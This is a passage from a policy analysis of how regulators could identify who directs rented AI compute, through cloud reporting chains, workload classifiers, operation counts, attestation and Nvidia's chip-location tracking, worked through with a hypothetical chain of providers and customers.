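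A large user could still divide its work among several providers, as bank customers once split their deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists, using methods that reveal only the names on both lists. They note that American competition law may restrict such exchanges, so the government would need to issue guidance first. Banking history suggests that a reporting duty achieves little without enforcement. American banks largely ignored theirs from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

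The remaining worry is that disclosure rules will drive customers away. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported customer identification as an important step but advised BIS to delay monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. A foreign developer that dislikes reporting its training runs to the US government can rent compute in another country, and the United States then loses both the business and the information. The 2024 proposal didn't count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers, so the developer might have avoided reporting without changing suppliers by signing with a subsidiary, unless that subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

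Egan and Heim reply that the United States could use its control over chip exports to press other countries to comply, preferably after trying diplomacy. The November 2026 rule already puts this kind of pressure on foreign data centres. Large customers would also find it harder to leave than small ones, especially during a chip shortage.

These objections are strong against a rule that covers every foreign account and against publishing details of training runs, but much weaker against a confidential report naming whoever rents a thousand or more advanced chips.

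### What each rule would show

In the table's hypothetical case, C is a listed American company, L and R are foreign, and L's model is large enough for each AI law to cover it and is on sale where that law applies. In the row for the licence policy, the cluster is in China.

| Rule | F | C | L | R | K | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's securities filings | Perhaps, as co-owner of V | Yes | Perhaps only as "Customer A" | Perhaps only as "Customer B" | No | No |
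| SB 53 and SB 315 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | Probably, as a shareholder in L | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes | No | Only if it markets a large model of its own | Only if it markets a model it has had developed |
| January 2026 licence policy | No | Yes, as recipient of the chips | Only with a listed location, headquarters or parent | Only with a listed location, headquarters or parent | Yes, if P is its ultimate parent and C knows about K | Perhaps, as the reason for listing K |
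| Malaysia's plan | No | Probably, as operator | No | No | No | No |
| 2024 proposal | No | Yes | In C's records | Yes, as a reseller | In R's records | Only people who own or control enough of K |
| Egan and Heim's scheme | No | Yes | Yes, above the limit | Yes, above the limit | If C asks R about subletting | If C traces K's owners |

L appears in most rows because it has a contract with the cloud company and a model to sell. K has neither, and the two schemes most likely to record its name are not law.

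A rule could name the directing party at every link with four facts about each contract for computing power:

- which chips the contract covers, by site, type, number and dates;
- the legal name of the customer;
- who chooses what the chips compute, whether that is the customer, a company it rents them to or a client it works for;
- who, if anyone, can direct that company through votes, contracts or other means.

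The supplier in each contract would send these facts to the same regulator and update them when they changed. The supplier would need a signed statement from its customer to answer the last two questions. A shared reference number for the cluster would let the regulator link the reports.

| Contract | Chips | Who chooses the jobs | Who can direct that company |
|---|---|---|---|
| V to C | 16,000 | L, R and their customers, under the contracts below | See below |
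| C to L | 9,000 | L | Probably nobody outside L |
| C to R | 7,000 | R or its other customers on 6,000; K on 1,000 | Depends on who owns R and those customers |
| R to K | 1,000 | K | P, if it can outvote H's other owners; otherwise perhaps nobody |

The regulator could fill in this table without knowing the price, the electricity bill, the purpose of the job or the number of operations, though it might want some of them for other reasons. F would not appear in the table, because it does not direct any of the chips' computation during C's lease. For the contract with R, C could report that R sublets 1,000 chips under a separate filing. The regulator would then find K's name in R's own report, so C would never have to see R's customer list.

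## Checking the declared user and the declared use

R's report to the regulator might leave K out, or repeat a false statement signed by K. C and the regulator therefore need a way to check what R and K declare. C already keeps many useful records about its customers' chips, and the chips can also supply some evidence. Most of these checks don't require anyone to read K's code or data.

### What a provider can see

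*Governing Through the Cloud* describes what compute providers know about their customers, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers. The table applies the paper's categories to R's account with C.

| Data | What C could learn about R's 7,000 chips | Could R or its customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names, payment cards, IP addresses and login times | Who opened the account, and roughly where its users are | Yes, much of it |
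| Billing records of chips and hours | The most computing the account could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and network traffic between servers | Which servers work together, and how hard | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Roughly what kind of job is running | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | Nearly everything about the job | C does not normally collect these |

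Providers gather most of this to send bills and keep the machines running. They also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

These readings can suggest that somebody else is using R's account. While K trained a model, its 1,000 chips would exchange a lot of data with one another and very little with R's other 6,000. C could infer that R's chips were running at least two separate jobs, but not that the jobs belonged to two companies, because two teams inside R would produce the same pattern.

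### Who the customer is

Identity verification links an account to a real person or company. For the largest customers, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Ordinary documents may become less reliable. By 2024 some websites claimed to use AI to generate plausible photos of fake identity cards, and forgers could fake company papers the same way.

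R could establish in this way that K exists, that its directors are real people and that P owns some of its shares. It would learn less about who directs K's work. A login from China might come from one of P's engineers or from a K employee visiting family. Even if every login came from Singapore, P could be sending K instructions by email.

C would normally check only R. Unless the law or its contract with C requires it, R has little reason to ask questions that might lose it K's business. C has a similar reason not to press R.

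### Training or inference

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running, usually whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference). A provider can start with the size of the order, since few customers need thousands of closely connected chips for anything except large-scale AI. It can then look at how the chips behave. In a large training run, they tend to stay busy at a steady rate, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet.

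*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends asking customers to declare what they are running, comparing each declaration with an automated classification, and following up doubtful cases. By 2024, classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy in research, but mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves under fairly uniform conditions. The paper warns that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

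Accuracy has since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected data from about 1,400 runs on nine chip models. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs.

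That false-alarm rate is still a problem when training is rare. If C checks 1,000 jobs and only ten are training, the classifier would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. C could avoid most false alarms by checking only jobs that use thousands of chips. However, the experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so the classifier's accuracy on a cluster like L's is uncertain.

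The readings are more trustworthy when C checks R than when a regulator checks C. R can't alter what C's monitoring software reports, but C could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say chips would need protection against tampering before a regulator could rely on this method to check the operator.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 so that they didn't have to rely on the operator's software. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They tested only one chip, and an inspector would need access to the building to use the method.

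An inspector wouldn't have to put a probe on every chip. If she chose ten of V's 16,000 chips at random, the chance that none belonged to L would be only about one in 4,000. She would need to choose 47 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of K's chips. These odds assume that C couldn't move jobs away from the probes.

A single meter outside the building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a way to recognise training from a whole site's power draw, but tests it on simulated data. The meter would also measure all the tenants together, so if it showed that someone at V's data centre was training a model, the regulator would still need other records to find out whether that was L or K.

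Deliberate disguise made training harder to detect in both sets of experiments, though it generally slowed the training too.

The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers now get better results by using more computing when a model answers questions, and that the two kinds of work may come to look more alike. A rule that restricts only training would then cover less of the computing that matters. Even with a perfect classifier, C would learn only that L was training something, because a coding model and a biology model could draw power in much the same way.

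### Counting the operations

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer has performed. A provider can calculate an upper limit from its billing records by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and by the time the customer had them. Multiplying that limit by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, gives a better estimate. The provider can assume a figure for utilisation or infer one from the chips' counters.

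An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, L's 9,000 chips would perform this many in 90 days:

9,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^25

If L used all of that on one model, the total would be well above 10^25 operations, the point at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below California's threshold of 10^26.

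The EU result doesn't depend much on the assumed utilisation, which would have to fall below about 14.5% to bring the total under 10^25. The California result depends more on the type of arithmetic. With 16-bit operations, the chips couldn't exceed 6.9 × 10^25 in 90 days even at full speed, so C could tell from its bills alone that L had stayed below the threshold. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit operations, which would raise the maximum to about 1.4 × 10^26, and C would need to know more about the job to rule out that L had crossed the threshold.

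Published estimates can differ for similar reasons. *Governing Through the Cloud* says a customer would need around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Assuming a chip speed of 989 trillion operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation. A regulator that asks providers for totals should therefore specify which chip speeds and types of operation to use in the calculation.

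Now suppose L rents 3,000 chips from each of three providers and divides the same training run evenly among them. Each provider would count about 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the EU line, so no single provider's record would show that L had crossed it. But the margin is smaller than the likely error in the estimate. A provider that assumed 45% utilisation instead of 40% would wrongly conclude that its chips alone had taken L over the line.

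L would still know its total and would have to notify the European Commission, but the Commission would lose an easy way to check L's figure. Using three providers isn't evidence of bad intent, since large developers often rent from several companies.

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a well-chosen threshold makes this kind of splitting impractical. If the next generation of models needs ten times as much computing as the threshold, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one. That is a good argument for a run that large, but L's run is less than three times the threshold, so three providers are enough.

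The paper also recommends recording the rate of computing as well as the total. If L used all 9,000 chips at one provider for 30 days and then moved to another, the first provider would see that L had been on course to pass 10^25 within about three more days. Recording the rate wouldn't help if L used 3,000 chips at each of three providers for 90 days, because each provider would see only a third of the rate.

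*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that divided runs will be hard to detect unless providers share information. A regulator that received all three totals could add them together if the three accounts were in L's name or the regulator knew L controlled them. The sum would be an upper limit for any one model, because L might have trained three smaller ones. L would then have to show how it had divided the work.

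### What a chip can prove

C can't tell from its measurements which program L ran or what data it used. Confidential computing might let L prove some of this without giving C the code. The hardware encrypts the customer's program and data while they are in use, with keys that the provider never has. It also supports attestation, a way to prove remotely what is running.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement, which works like a fingerprint. A regulator can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined. The GPU supplies its own report, which, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), shows that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product and identifies its driver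 and firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip).

L might use attestation to prove that an approved program had counted its operations, or that it had run a particular safety test. This would be especially useful to a developer whose landlord is a competitor, as SpaceX is for Anthropic, because the regulator could get the answer it needed without the landlord learning anything about the model.

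Such proofs are still far from routine. *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated them in commercial use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said existing uses of confidential computing were probably limited. One was a UK AI Security Institute pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations.

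Attestation also covers only the chips that take part. L could prove that one cluster had performed 2.8 × 10^25 operations, but not that it had no other clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a proposed, early-stage chip design that would help verify such negative claims by accounting for all of a chip's computing. A regulator would still need a complete list of L's chips.

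A valid attestation also does not show who the customer is acting for. K could run exactly the program the regulator approved and give P the results.

### Where the chips are

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to give more information about where their chips are, for use in US government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the requirement relies on a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which then covered more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the world's stock, which Epoch AI put at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

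The tool was originally voluntary, so an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a weak defence against smuggling. Nvidia first added some pressure in South-East Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies there had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to chips.

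Nvidia's method estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a December 2025 Reuters report published by Republic World, says the estimate could indicate which country a chip is in. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be nearby on a congested network.

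V's chips would get weaker protection than newer ones. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers cryptographic attestation only for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties for companies that don't comply.

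Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily operators use their chips, memory and network links. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used similar readings, so Fleet Intelligence's data might help distinguish training from inference. Nvidia presents the tool mainly as a way to manage data centres and can't use it to switch chips off.

It is less clear who would see the data. The software sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) adds that a spokesperson earlier said regulators would contact users directly if they wanted information. Some foreign customers may distrust any such tool. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia strongly denies that there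 are any.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. According to The Standard, the bill would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have obtained them.

Location data can't show who is using a chip remotely, and Nvidia seems to recognise this. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has been asking cloud customers to promise that restricted companies won't use its chips remotely. C may never have heard of K, so it could make that promise in good faith.

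### On whose instructions

A location check, a workload classifier and an operation count would give the same results whether K decides to train a translation model and sell it under its own name, or P chooses the model, writes the code and tells K to run it. In both cases, the chips are in the same building, perform the same number of operations and draw the same power.

Other evidence might differ, since P might have a contract with K, pay for the chips or receive the finished weights. C could notice a large data transfer to an address in China, but might not know whether the files were weights, or whether K had sent them to P or to its own engineers. An investigator would learn more from K's emails and bank statements than from another month of power readings.

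The measurements can still expose a false declaration. If K says it is answering customers' questions but its chips appear to be training a model day and night, R has good reason to ask for an explanation. R could then ask who wanted the model and who will receive it. But if K correctly declares that it is training a model and lies only about who the model is for, the measurements will match its declaration.

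### How far banks are a useful comparison

Banks face similar problems when they check their customers, such as customers splitting their deposits. The closest other parallel is a payment that one bank makes on behalf of another, whose customers it may not know. The paying bank depends on the other bank's checks, just as C depends on R's. It can ask how the other bank checks its customers, watch for unusual activity and end the relationship if the answers are poor. C could do the same with R.

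Payments are easier to trace than compute, though. When money moves between banks, both banks normally record the amount, so an investigator can follow it from one account to the next. But if L trains one model at three cloud companies, their bills contain nothing that links the three jobs. Bank records might be the best way to discover P's role. If P sent K $17.5 million a year, the cost of K's chips, an investigator would have good reason to ask what P was getting in return.

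Timing also matters more for compute than for banking. A bank can freeze money that is still in an account and return it later, but R can't recall weights that K has already copied. Checks before a large job begins are therefore more useful than even an excellent investigation afterwards.

Cloud companies do have the advantage of fewer customers. A large bank has millions, while C has two on this cluster and can investigate both in detail. But having so few customers also makes each one harder to refuse. R pays almost 44% of C's income from the cluster, and few banks would lose that large a share of their income by closing a suspicious account.

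Banks also work under international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes a similar body for compute, but doubts that governments would share the same interest in making it work. Most countries want to stop terrorists from moving money, but a country that wants to attract data centres and is less worried about AI might see an advantage in requiring fewer checks than its neighbours.
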